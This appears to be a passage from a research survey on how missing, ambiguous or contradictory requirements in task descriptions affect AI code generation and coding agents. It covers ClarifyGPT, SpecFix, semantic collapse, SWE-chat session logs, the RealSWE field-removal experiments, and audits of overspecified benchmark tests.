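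The comparison favours SpecValidator, though, because it was trained on thousands of mutations made by the same tool and under the same rules as those in the test. The large models were given only a one-line definition of each label and at most four examples. Part of SpecValidator's lead may therefore come from having learned how GPT-5-mini damages text, although it also flagged some unaltered benchmark tasks, which suggests that it learned more than that.

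### Why omission is hard to see

SpecValidator's most common mistake was confusing descriptions that lacked a requirement with clean ones. A typo leaves an odd spelling, and a vague description contains unusually broad words. But "sort a given matrix according to the sum of its rows" is a normal English sentence, with no sign that "in ascending order" was removed. It would even be complete for a user who doesn't mind whether the sort is ascending or descending.

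Whether a requirement is missing depends on what the user wants, which isn't in the text. A reader can only suspect an omission, either because similar descriptions usually include more detail or because two programs fit the text but differ in a way that seems likely to matter.

The models tested by Larbi and colleagues mostly recognised omissions more easily than ambiguity, which seems to contradict this. The likely reason is that those omissions were much larger. It is easier to notice that a description lacks its function name, types and examples than that it lacks a single condition, because without that condition it still looks normal.

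False statements should be harder still. A description that asks for descending order by mistake doesn't even have a gap to notice.

### Comparing several programs

A model that is bad at judging a description might still reveal a defect through the code it writes. If a text has two readings, some of the model's programs might follow one and some the other. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, turned this idea into a procedure:

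1. A model reads the description and writes some test inputs, including unusual ones. A script then produces many more through small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
2. The model writes several programs from the description, with the randomness turned up so that they can differ.
3. The system runs every program on every input and groups the programs that give identical outputs. Each group is a semantic cluster.
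4. If there is only one cluster, the system treats the description as clear and returns one of the programs.
5. If there are more, the system shows the model one program from each cluster. The model works out which part of the description led to the difference and writes a question for the user.

One MBPP description asks only for a function "to sort a list of elements". The programs ClarifyGPT generated from it gave different outputs, so it asked whether the order should be ascending or descending. It flagged 140 of the 427 tasks in a hand-checked version of MBPP. After ten people answered its questions, GPT-4's pass@1 on the full set rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. The participants learned what each program should do from its test cases, so some of the gain may come from expected outputs they revealed in their answers.

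The procedure needs inputs that a script can generate and outputs that a script can compare, so it is a poor fit for programs that read images or files, or that return nothing.

Jia and colleagues use the same clusters in SpecFix, a system that repairs the description without asking anyone. It samples 20 programs and calculates two measures. Semantic entropy measures how much the programs disagree:

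SE = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of programs in cluster i. It is 0 if all programs behave the same way and about 0.33 (with natural logarithms) if they split 90 to 10. Example consistency is the average share of the description's own examples that the programs get right.

SpecFix then chooses a target program. If any clusters pass all the examples, it takes one from the largest of these. Otherwise, it has the model fix a program from the largest cluster until the program passes. Finally, it gives the model the chosen program and the rejected ones, and prompts it to make a small change to the description that favours the chosen one.

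One description says to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". Both steps were meant to apply to the vowels, but only 10% of DeepSeek-V3's programs did this. The rest swapped the case of only the consonants. After SpecFix inserted "Additionally" between the two instructions, every program was correct.

On average, SpecFix changed 24% of the descriptions in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and pass@1 on those rose by about 15 points. Across the full benchmarks the gain was about 3.6 points. (The paper reports an absolute gain of 4.3%, but its own scores show that this is a relative figure.)

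Most of the improvement seems to come from the examples. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, reducing disagreement alone raised the score by 0.9% in relative terms, matching the examples alone raised it by 4.2%, and doing both raised it by 6.8%. SpecFix changed 40% of the HumanEval+ descriptions with GPT-4o and 20% with DeepSeek-V3. The descriptions were the same, so whether SpecFix changes a description depends on the model as well as the text.

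### What disagreement proves

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, worked out what follows from disagreement. Let E be the probability that a randomly chosen program gives the wrong output on a randomly chosen input, and let D be the probability that two such programs give different outputs. If two outputs differ, at least one is wrong, so

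D ≤ 2E.

If each input has only one right output, any disagreement between programs proves that the model sometimes writes a wrong one. But some inputs have several right outputs. For example, two programs that order tied rows differently may both be acceptable.

The inequality doesn't work in reverse. If every program makes the same mistake on every input, D is 0 and E is 1.

In an experiment with 16 models, ten programs per task and 1,000 inputs, the programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks that had errors. When all ten programs agreed, their outputs were still wrong 19% of the time on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% across all tasks. Agreement is some evidence of correctness, at least on clean descriptions, but checking for it misses many errors.

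Difficult tasks also cause programs to disagree, so disagreement doesn't prove that the description is defective. In the Orchid experiment, Yang and colleagues measured how often two programs generated from the same description had different test results. For DeepSeek-V3, ambiguity raised this rate on HumanEval+ tasks from 6.8% to 17.5%. The rate was already 17.1% on the harder BigCodeBench tasks with clean descriptions. A system that asks a question whenever programs disagree will therefore interrupt many users whose descriptions are fine.

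### When all the programs are wrong in the same way

The more serious problem for ClarifyGPT's approach is a defective description that causes no disagreement among the generated programs. In a case described by Jia and colleagues, the task is to remove "repeating" connections from a graph, which could mean deleting the extra copies or deleting every connection that appears more than once. An example in the description supports the second reading, but all 20 of DeepSeek-V3's programs followed the first. SpecFix detected the problem because the programs failed the example, but ClarifyGPT's check would have treated the description as clear.

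In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often this happens. They start from a description d that several different programs fit, one of which is the intended program P*. Semantic collapse occurs when all the programs a model writes from d fall into a single cluster. It is benign if the programs in that cluster behave like P*, and detrimental if they behave like another program. Nobody can tell which has happened without tests or another source of truth.

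In one case, an MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list containing integers, other numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote code that returns the largest number of any kind, but the tests require the largest integer.

Their algorithm for detecting a collapse draws one program at a time, up to a limit of k. It keeps the first program as a representative and runs each new one on the same test inputs. If a program gives a different output, the algorithm stops, because one exception is enough to rule out a collapse. If all k programs match, it records a collapse. The algorithm therefore needs only a few programs to detect clear disagreement, but must draw all k to record a collapse.

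Richter and Papadakis applied this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, usually with k = 10. They counted a collapse as detrimental if none of the programs passed the benchmark's tests. The damaged descriptions for MBPP came from Larbi and colleagues, and those for HumanEval and LiveCodeBench came from the companion study by Akli and colleagues.

Damaged descriptions increased disagreement by a factor of 2.79 on average, but all ten programs still agreed on 50% to 73% of the damaged MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the defect. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini as shares of all tasks, except in the last column, which is calculated from the previous two.

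| Damaged descriptions | Clean version: all ten agree and are wrong | Damaged version: all ten agree | Damaged version: all ten agree and are wrong | Wrong, out of those that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 11.1% | 50.3% | 23.0% | 46% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 11.1% | 56.1% | 32.3% | 58% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.1% | 57.1% | 49.7% | 87% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 3.0% | 76.2% | 11.0% | 14% |
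| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 32.4% | 53.3% | 31.9% | 60% |

When ten programs generated from an ambiguous MBPP description agreed, they were wrong nearly half the time. The HumanEval figure is much lower, probably because most of its descriptions still have examples that point to the right program. The figure for contradictory descriptions is a poor measure of correctness because the tests accept only one way of resolving each contradiction. However, all ten programs often resolved a contradiction in the same way, so comparing them would not have revealed it.

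The other two models showed the same pattern. Across all three models, detrimental collapse affected 10% to 16% of clean MBPP tasks and 23% to 55% of damaged ones. On LiveCodeBench, it affected 18% to 32% of clean tasks, and damaging the descriptions made almost no difference. LiveCodeBench tasks are hard contest problems, so a model probably settles on the same wrong method each time. Detrimental collapse can therefore indicate either a bad description or a hard problem.

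These experiments compared programs on inputs from the benchmark's own tests, which a real user wouldn't have. With 1,000 generated inputs instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of detrimental collapse rose slightly on most of the damaged sets, by a factor of up to 1.14, but fell by almost half on damaged LiveCodeBench tasks. Better inputs can evidently reveal some disagreement between programs that other inputs miss, but they don't eliminate detrimental collapse.

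### A simulated dialogue

Richter and Papadakis also tested how collapse affects a system that asks questions. They followed ClarifyGPT's procedure with GPT-4.1-mini, and a language model that knew the intended program played the user. If the sampled programs disagreed, the system asked a question, added the answer to the description and sampled again. It returned a program once all the samples agreed.

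On ambiguous MBPP tasks, the share solved rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after one question and to 51.3% after about four, still 24.5 points below the score on the clean tasks. The share rose from 32.7% to 51.3% for incomplete descriptions, but only from 11.2% to 13.8% for contradictory ones. On damaged HumanEval tasks, the dialogue raised the share solved to 82.9%, 1.2 points below the clean score.

The system failed to solve 48.7% of the ambiguous MBPP tasks. In 23.0% of all the ambiguous tasks, the first set of programs agreed on a wrong answer, so the system asked no questions. In the other 25.7%, it asked at least one question but still produced a wrong program. Richter and Papadakis attribute this partly to the system basing its questions on differences between the programs. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the system will ask about empty lists, even if the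 real mistake is elsewhere.

The dialogue stops only when all the programs agree, so by the end agreement no longer distinguished failed tasks from successful ones. The share of tasks with detrimental collapse, where the programs agree but are wrong, rose from 23.0% to 48.7%, which was every task that failed. The questions hadn't necessarily made the programs worse, but they had removed the disagreement that could have served as a warning.

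A real user might do better than the simulated one by volunteering a requirement nobody asked about, or worse by misunderstanding the question. Neither would help with the 23.0%, because those users would never see a question.

### How many identical programs are enough

One response to collapse is to sample more programs. Suppose a model has a probability ε of writing a program that behaves differently from the others. The chance that k independent programs all miss this alternative is (1 − ε)ᵏ. To push that chance down to δ or less, we need

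k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Richter and Papadakis adapted this bound from Valentin and colleagues. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

When k = 10, ε is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. So even if ten programs are identical, the chance that an eleventh would be different could still be as high as about 26%. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of programs, with the approximate cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 378 tasks of MBPP+.

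| Identical programs | Chance of a different next program that remains possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | up to 45% | $6.52 |
| 10 | up to 26% | $13.04 |
| 25 | up to 11% | $32.60 |
| 300 | up to 1% | $391 |

The exact number for 1% is 299. That many is easy to justify for one important function, but harder for every function in a large project.

The results also show the limits of small samples. On ambiguous MBPP tasks, Qwen3-32B's programs all agreed in 73.0% of cases with ten samples but in only 23.8% with 25, so most of the apparent agreement came from drawing too few samples. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure fell much less, from 59.8% to 52.6%.

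Sampling more programs does reduce detrimental collapse. For GPT-4.1-mini on clean MBPP tasks, the rate fell from 19.6% with five programs to 11.1% with ten and 8.5% with 25. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the rate from 15.1% to 10.3% without requiring more programs. On clean HumanEval tasks, however, the rate was 3.0% with both ten and 25 programs.

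Even certainty that a model will always write the same program would not show that the program is correct, because the bound covers only which programs the model tends to write, and correctness depends on what the user wants. For example, if a user wants descending order but forgets to mention it, a model that always sorts in ascending order unless told otherwise can produce 300 identical programs that are all wrong, and generating more would not correct the error.

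Disagreement between programs is therefore worth examining and perhaps asking the user about. Even when the programs agree, a system still needs some independent evidence of what the user wants, such as the worked examples that SpecFix relies on.

### Signals inside the model

Richter and Papadakis suggest looking for uncertainty inside the model instead of in its finished programs. A model might assign lower probabilities to its tokens when a description is unclear, even if it writes the same program every time.

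So far, systems haven't been good at telling when a description is defective. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested 17 measures of uncertainty on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The measures included token probabilities, disagreement between samples and the verdicts of a judging model. Each was scored by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing program looks more uncertain than a randomly chosen passing one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1. The best measure for each model and benchmark scored between 0.598 and 0.696, and no measure was best in every case.

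They also tried six measures taken before the model wrote any code, which would be the most useful kind for catching a bad description early. The highest AUC was 0.70, for CodeLlama on HumanEval+, but most were between 0.52 and 0.62. Telling the models that they could decline to answer didn't reliably make them decline when their code was wrong.

The experiment measured whether code failed, not whether descriptions were defective. Larger models may also give better signals. Rathnasuriya and Yang found systematic differences between passing and failing programs in the models' internal representations, the numbers a model computes before it chooses each token. These differences didn't appear in the token probabilities. The researchers call this evidence exploratory, and it is not yet known whether a detector built on it would work on new tasks.

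## What developers really ask coding agents, and what the missing information costs

Systems are poor at noticing that a requirement is missing, so the results depend heavily on what people include in their requests. Logs of thousands of real coding-agent sessions are now available, and one experiment strips benchmark tasks of the kinds of information that real users leave out.

### Recorded sessions

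*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who use Entire, an open-source tool that saves an agent's transcripts alongside the code, and who opted in to publishing their logs. Each log contains the user's messages, the agent's replies and the commands the agent ran. It also links to the resulting commit (the saved set of code changes) and records which lines the agent wrote. By September 2026 the collection had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

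A language model read the conversations and marked each message in which the user corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. In Claude Code sessions, these made up about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% with interruptions included. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns. Of the code that agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in a commit.

Baumann and colleagues count it as a correction when a user adds information that the agent didn't have, so the 50.2% is not a failure rate. In the same kind of automatic rating, 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50 out of 100 for success. Users also sometimes push back when nothing was wrong with their request. One user asked for an update to a README file, but the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted it and sent the same request again, word for word.

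The sample is also unusual because the users are early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The dataset leaves out sessions where the user gave up and discarded everything, since those logs never reach a commit. This makes agents look more successful than they are.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied why users push back. They combined 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 from another logging tool and had a language model extract every episode in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. A second pass removed nearly half of these episodes for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed a sample and judged 93% of the episodes in it to be genuine.

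In 27% of the episodes, the agent misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those, the request had left out important information. For example, one developer asked for pagination and got infinite scrolling instead of separate pages. But across all episodes, an unclear or incomplete instruction was a cause in only 15%, while failure to follow a clear instruction was a cause in 36%.

The 15% figure is rough, because the model's labels for causes matched the experts' labels only 72% of the time, and the cause couldn't be determined from the log in 27% of the episodes. The figure is probably also too low. An episode counts only if the developer noticed the problem and objected in the chat, and someone who forgets to mention a requirement may well forget to check it too.

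### What an opening request contains

*RealSWE* examines the requests themselves. The researchers took an early release of SWE-chat with 5,851 sessions and kept the first request of each session if it asked for new code or debugging, which gave 1,589 requests. More than half of these were text that an agent or another tool had produced, or didn't contain the task. The researchers removed them and analysed the remaining 718.

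They sorted the content into fields based on GitHub's standard issue forms. A bug report can contain the observed failure, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the failure, environment details (such as software versions) and additional information (such as links and dates). A feature request can contain the requested feature, the motivation for it and additional information. The table shows how often each field appears in real requests and in the descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

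| Field | Real requests | Benchmark descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Bug: observed failure | 99.8% | 100% |
| Bug: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug: reproduction steps | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug: environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Bug: additional information | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| Feature: what to add | 99.7% | 100% |
| Feature: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Feature: additional information | 29.6% | 53.4% |

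Developers gave just the failure or the feature, or that plus some additional information, in 88% of real requests, compared with only 7% of benchmark descriptions. The style of 87% of the real requests was casual, while 94% of the benchmark descriptions were formal.

So developers report what went wrong and leave out what should happen instead. The Auckland students' failed prompts often had a similar gap. But this describes only the developers' opening requests, and the amount of pushback in SWE-chat shows that developers add a good deal later. An empty field also doesn't always mean that information is missing. "This crashes on empty input" implies that the program shouldn't crash, although it leaves open what the program should return.

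### The same tasks with less information

The main experiment in *RealSWE* measures the effect of these gaps. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to sort the text of each benchmark description into the fields, without rewriting it. They kept only tasks that had every field, so that each field could be included or left out, and after a quality check they had 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the descriptions in the style most common in real requests, which is casual, imperative and confident. Code, error messages, file paths and the hidden tests stayed the same.

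In the realistic version of the benchmark, about three-quarters of the tasks kept only the description of the failure or feature. The others also kept the additional information. Seven models attempted the original and realistic versions of all 381 tasks, three times each. Each model had a limit of 100 steps and ran in mini-SWE-agent, a simple framework in which the model works through a command line. The table shows the percentage of tasks resolved and the change in percentage points.

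| Model | Original | Realistic | Change | Change, bug fixes | Change, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
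| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

Every model scored lower with the less detailed descriptions, by an average of 6.4 points, or 13.6% of its original score. Scores fell 9.1 points on bug fixes but only 3.7 on feature requests. The agents did little extra work to make up for the missing detail, taking 1.8% more steps on average.

The order of the models changed too. MiMo V2.5 Pro went from fourth place to second, past Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task. The shift between those two models was 3.7 points, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 7.3. However, they were one point apart originally and are half a point apart on realistic requests, so the models that changed places were nearly tied. A small difference on a leaderboard is therefore a poor basis for choosing between two similar models. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first and MiniMax M3 last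 in both versions.

### Which information matters

The realistic version changes both the information and the style, so either or both could be responsible for the 6.4 points. To separate their effects, the researchers ran four of the models on a series of versions. The first contains all the original information in casual style, and each later version drops one more field. The table shows the percentage of bug fixes resolved.

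| Bug report | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiMo V2.5 Pro | MiMo V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 59.4 | 56.2 | 54.9 | 54.5 |
| All information, casual style | 57.8 | 56.4 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| Additional information removed | 55.9 | 57.1 | 53.3 | 51.6 |
| Environment removed as well | 56.6 | 54.9 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Reproduction steps removed as well | 56.6 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 52.8 |
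| Desired behaviour removed as well | 48.1 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 45.7 |

Removing the desired behaviour, the last step, lowered scores by 8.0 points on average, and the loss was statistically significant for all four models. The three earlier removals together lowered scores by 1.8 points. Their only significant effect was an improvement when MiMo V2.5 worked without the environment details, which is hard to explain except as chance. The scores are noisy enough that, with 192 tasks, reproduction steps could easily add a point or two without anyone being able to tell.

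The order of removal doesn't seem to explain the result. When the researchers also tested the two DeepSeek models by adding the desired behaviour to five different combinations of the other fields, scores rose in all ten cases, by 6.4 to 10.4 points.

On average, casual style made no difference to bug fixes. It lowered results on feature requests by 1.8 points, but the effect varied between models and none of the eight comparisons was significant. This fits the small average losses from typos and rewording in the earlier experiments. However, the test covered only one kind of casual writing, produced by a language model told to preserve the content. When people write casually, they also tend to leave things out.

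For feature requests, motivation was the field that seemed to help. Removing it lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but most of that drop came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which lost 7.1 points, while the other three models lost between 1.8 and 2.8. The evidence is borderline, since the confidence interval for the average just excludes zero but the researchers' significance test gives a p-value of 0.076. Their advice to state why a feature is needed is probably worth following because it takes only one sentence, but the evidence is much stronger for the advice to state the desired behaviour of a bug fix.

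Feature requests probably lose less because they state the desired result, as in one of the tasks, "Add a skip-checks option to the runserver command". A bug report can describe a failure in detail without saying what should happen instead.

The researchers merged SWE-bench Pro's test-based list of requirements into the description before sorting the text into fields, which affects the size of the result. In a bug report, most of the list would count as desired behaviour, so removing that field also removes information that came from the tests. In a feature request, much of the list would count as part of the feature and stay. This would help explain why bug fixes lost more. It also means that an ordinary user who adds one sentence about the expected result may gain less than 8 points. Separate results for the two source benchmarks would show how much this matters.

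*Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2026) takes a similar approach to the main experiment. It rewrites existing benchmark tasks as user-style requests, using patterns from real interactions with developers. According to *RealSWE*, these rewrites change several properties of a description at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused a drop in performance.

The results by field show why two such benchmarks could report quite different losses and still be consistent. Shortening a bug report by cutting the environment details and reproduction steps should lower the score very little, while an equally short rewrite that omits the desired behaviour should lower it by about 8 points. The reported loss therefore depends on how often the rewriting removes the desired behaviour, on the mix of bug fixes and features, and on whether the loss is given in percentage points or relative to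 the original score.

### What an agent can find out for itself

An agent can look up a library's installed version without the user's help, using one command, and it can often write a short script that triggers the failure. In *RealSWE*, the environment details were especially easy to replace because the agent worked inside that environment. For 101 of the candidate bug fixes, the original description had no environment details, and the researchers had taken them from the same environment. A developer whose program fails only on a customer's machine should still mention which machine it is.

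The desired behaviour is different because an agent can't find it by running a command. One of the tasks concerns Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The realistic request is to fix "the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing", followed by a warning about the term "mysql". A developer could make Sphinx treat "MySQL" and "mysql" as separate terms, or keep treating them as one term and drop the error. Either change would remove the warning, and the code only shows Sphinx's current behaviour, which the user wants to change.

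Even so, it is often easy to guess what the user wants. Another task, for example, is to stop a selection tool in the plotting library Matplotlib from "forcing the axes limits to include 0". Given only the observed failure, the four models still resolved 46% of the bug-fix tasks, about four-fifths of the 56% they resolved with the original text.

Full issue reports leave gaps as well. Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, compared 163 real issues from Python and Java projects with the developers' discussions and final fixes, and found an average of 4.5 requirements per task that the issue had left implicit. One issue reports that importing tab-separated files strips spaces that should be kept. It doesn't mention that the import of comma-separated files, which uses some of the same code, must not change.

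They ran three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. On average, the agents resolved 31.5% of the tasks. A language model then compared each failed attempt with the list of implicit requirements and a reference plan, and recorded the first stage at which the attempt went wrong. In most combinations of agent and model, the most common first error was a missed requirement, which accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs.

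Agents did worst on matters such as code structure and naming, even though they could usually have found the conventions in the project itself. Codex covered only 42% of the points about structure, and Claude Code covered 54%. Agents also miss information because they don't look for it, so a longer request isn't the only remedy.

These percentages probably overstate the role of requirements somewhat. Zhou and colleagues derived the implicit requirements from the fix the project accepted, and a developer's choice between two reasonable options can look like a requirement afterwards. Counting only the first error in each failure also raises the share attributed to requirements, since they come before planning and coding. The automatic judge seems reliable, as its verdicts matched human ones on 46 of 50 failures.

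The most extreme case is a requirement that nobody had thought of when the task was written. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) collects changes to open-source projects in which the maintainers later found and fixed a defect, and tests whether an agent avoids that defect when it does the original task. Eleven models resolved 60.7% of the tasks as stated, but 14.8% when the code also had to avoid the later defect. This is a very demanding standard, because the human developers had missed the same defects the first time. The score doesn't penalise agents for adding needless precautions.

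### Stronger models and longer jobs

The results in *RealSWE* come from one simple framework, and the framework can matter. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved about 40% of the tasks in both Codex and Claude Code, but it missed requirements in 26% of its runs in Codex and 41% in Claude Code. Each RealSWE task is also a single message with no reply, so the user can't object and the agent can't ask questions, though asking often helps. Some hidden tests are overspecified, which lowers the scores on both versions.

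The experiment's most important limit is that it includes no leading model. The researchers name GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 as missing, and stronger models have come out since. Among the seven models tested, the higher-scoring ones didn't lose less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had both the highest score and one of the two largest losses. But the seven scored within 20 points of each other, which is a poor basis for predicting how a much stronger model would do.

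*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 75 benchmark tasks, both from detailed descriptions and in conversation with a simulated user who had the full requirements. The user, modelled on the terse and demanding developers common in SWE-chat, started with a vague request, inspected the agent's code and revealed the requirements one at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 50.7% of the tasks from the full descriptions and 26.7% in conversation. GPT-5.5 went from 48.0% to 24.7%.

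The loss of about 24 points is much larger than any in RealSWE, but most of it doesn't seem to come from the vague opening. The best models' first plans, based on that opening and the project's code, already covered more than 80% of the hidden goals on some measures, although the model that graded the plans was probably generous. The user had normally revealed the rest by the end of the session. When Raghavendra and colleagues classified the failures, technical mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, while misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up 14%. Another 12% were faults in the test, because the simulated user had never mentioned the requirement. These models mainly had trouble keeping track of requirements and implementing them correctly over a long session, so a developer who knows all the requirements at the start would do well to write them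 down then.

Missing information does far more harm when the agent has to build something new. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases 100 tasks on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000 to the freelancer. Clients on such jobs start with an incomplete description and give the rest in conversation. When clients added requirements in the original conversations, 69% of those additions came in the first quarter of the conversation.

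GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed every test in 6% of the tasks when given only the incomplete request and its accompanying files, and GLM-5.3 Flash did so in 5%. With the complete requirements, their success rates were 75% and 71%. The missing information therefore lowered success rates by 69 and 66 percentage points, compared with about 10 points for bug fixes in RealSWE.

One reason for the contrast is that an agent working on a large existing project can find much of the missing information in the project itself. It can see how the program runs and what its data look like, and the existing behaviour rules out most wrong answers. New software provides little of this. The scoring also contributes, because the tests expect a particular way of starting the program and particular forms of input and output. An agent that hasn't seen those details can build something the client would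 like and still fail every test. The 6% therefore measures how often the agent matched an unstated specification exactly, and a client who could look at the result and ask for changes might be satisfied more often.

Li and colleagues compared results with and without the missing requirements only on Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, which aren't the strongest models in the study. The strongest, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% after questioning a simulated client. No experiment has yet repeated the field-by-field removals from RealSWE on a model that strong.

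Companies that build coding tools have moved their own tests towards short requests. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has a benchmark called CursorBench, whose tasks Epoch AI describes as ambiguous and taken from real sessions. One task, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, is just an error trace with the word "fix". Cognition, which has its own benchmark, FrontierCode, argues in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the newest models need much less guidance than older benchmarks give them. FrontierCode's task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the agent has to infer what the project's maintainer wants.

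Scores on such benchmarks are a better guide to everyday use, at least if the tasks resemble the user's own. But they can't show how much a short description hurts performance, because each task has only one description. A model that fails when given only an error trace might also have failed with a full report.

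## Audits of tests that demand more than the description says

A program can meet every requirement in the description and still fail hidden tests that check requirements the description omits, so a failed test doesn't always mean the program is wrong. This is a serious objection to much of the evidence so far. The deletion experiments removed requirements but kept the tests for them, and benchmark tasks from real projects may have had such gaps from the start.

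### Three reasons for failing a test

If the description of the matrix task asks for ascending order and the program puts the largest row sum first, the system has misread the text. If the description doesn't mention the order, the same program reflects a reasonable reading that the user did not intend. A program can also fail over an arbitrary detail. For example, a test may require a certain error message for an empty matrix, although the description doesn't give the wording and the user doesn't care about it.

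Pass@1 counts all of these as the same failure. Misreadings and unintended readings both matter to users because the program does the wrong thing, but they need different remedies. A system that reads descriptions better will avoid misreadings, but it needs more information to avoid unintended readings. An arbitrary detail normally doesn't affect the user unless other software depends on it, such as by searching a log for the exact message.

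Whether a detail is arbitrary depends on the user, so it is often unclear which details are arbitrary. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a HumanEval task about two words that doesn't specify the answer when the second word is empty. When a model turned the task into formal specifications by two routes, one route mostly led to "true" for this case and the other mostly to "false". Either answer is acceptable to a user who never enters an empty word.

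### The Spec-Test Coverage Gap

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for overspecified tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In one of their examples, an issue reports that the date widget in Django, a Python web framework, crashes when a request contains a very large year, month or day. The hidden test requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0" for such input, a value the issue doesn't mention. A fix that returned the submitted values, as the widget already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

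Such tests are common because developers usually write them to confirm that their own fix works, without considering other fixes. To find them, Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, but not the project's code or the original fix. The models had to imagine competent developers who knew the project and had read the description, but had not seen the tests or the original fix, and judge whether every correct fix these developers wrote would pass the tests.

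The models answered on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Score | What the tests check |
|---|---|
| 1 | Behaviour that the description states almost word for word |
| 2 | Only what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error |
| 3 | One valid choice among several, such as an exact message or order |
| 4 | How the developer wrote the fix, such as a private function or a name the description doesn't give |

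A task is flagged if both models score it 3 or 4. One reasonable fix that the tests would reject is enough for a flag, even if most developers would write a fix that passes. A flag therefore doesn't show how often the tests reject correct code.

Aggarwal and Hu checked the judges on tasks already known to be overspecified or fair. The overspecified tasks included 112 that OpenAI had left out of Verified and whose tests all three human annotators had thought might reject valid fixes. Another 75 came from Pro, where a different team had later repaired tests that were too narrow. The fair tasks were 157 from Verified that the annotators had approved and that at least 90% of the top 30 public submissions had solved, with clearly different patches.

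The researchers developed their instructions on 138 of these 344 tasks and used the other 206 for a single final test. In that test, the judges flagged 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks (89%) and 4 of the 94 fair ones (4%). Using two judges greatly reduced false flags, since GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 18% of the fair tasks. These were all clear cases, so the judges' accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown. None of the known fair tasks came from Pro.

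Across the full collections, the method flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). Both figures are surprisingly high, given that people had already screened Verified for this fault and Pro's creators had added lists of requirements and function names to prevent it.

### Relaxing the tests

On average, 31% of the top 30 submissions to Verified resolved a flagged task, compared with 88% for the other tasks. Tests that reject correct code could explain this gap, but the flagged tasks could also be harder. Aggarwal and Hu therefore compared tasks for which OpenAI's annotators had estimated similar repair times.

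| Estimated time to fix | Tasks flagged | Resolved, flagged | Resolved, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 58% | 16% | 68% |

Harder tasks have more flags, but the gap is more than 50 points at every difficulty level, so difficulty probably doesn't explain all of it. However, estimated repair time is only a rough measure of difficulty.

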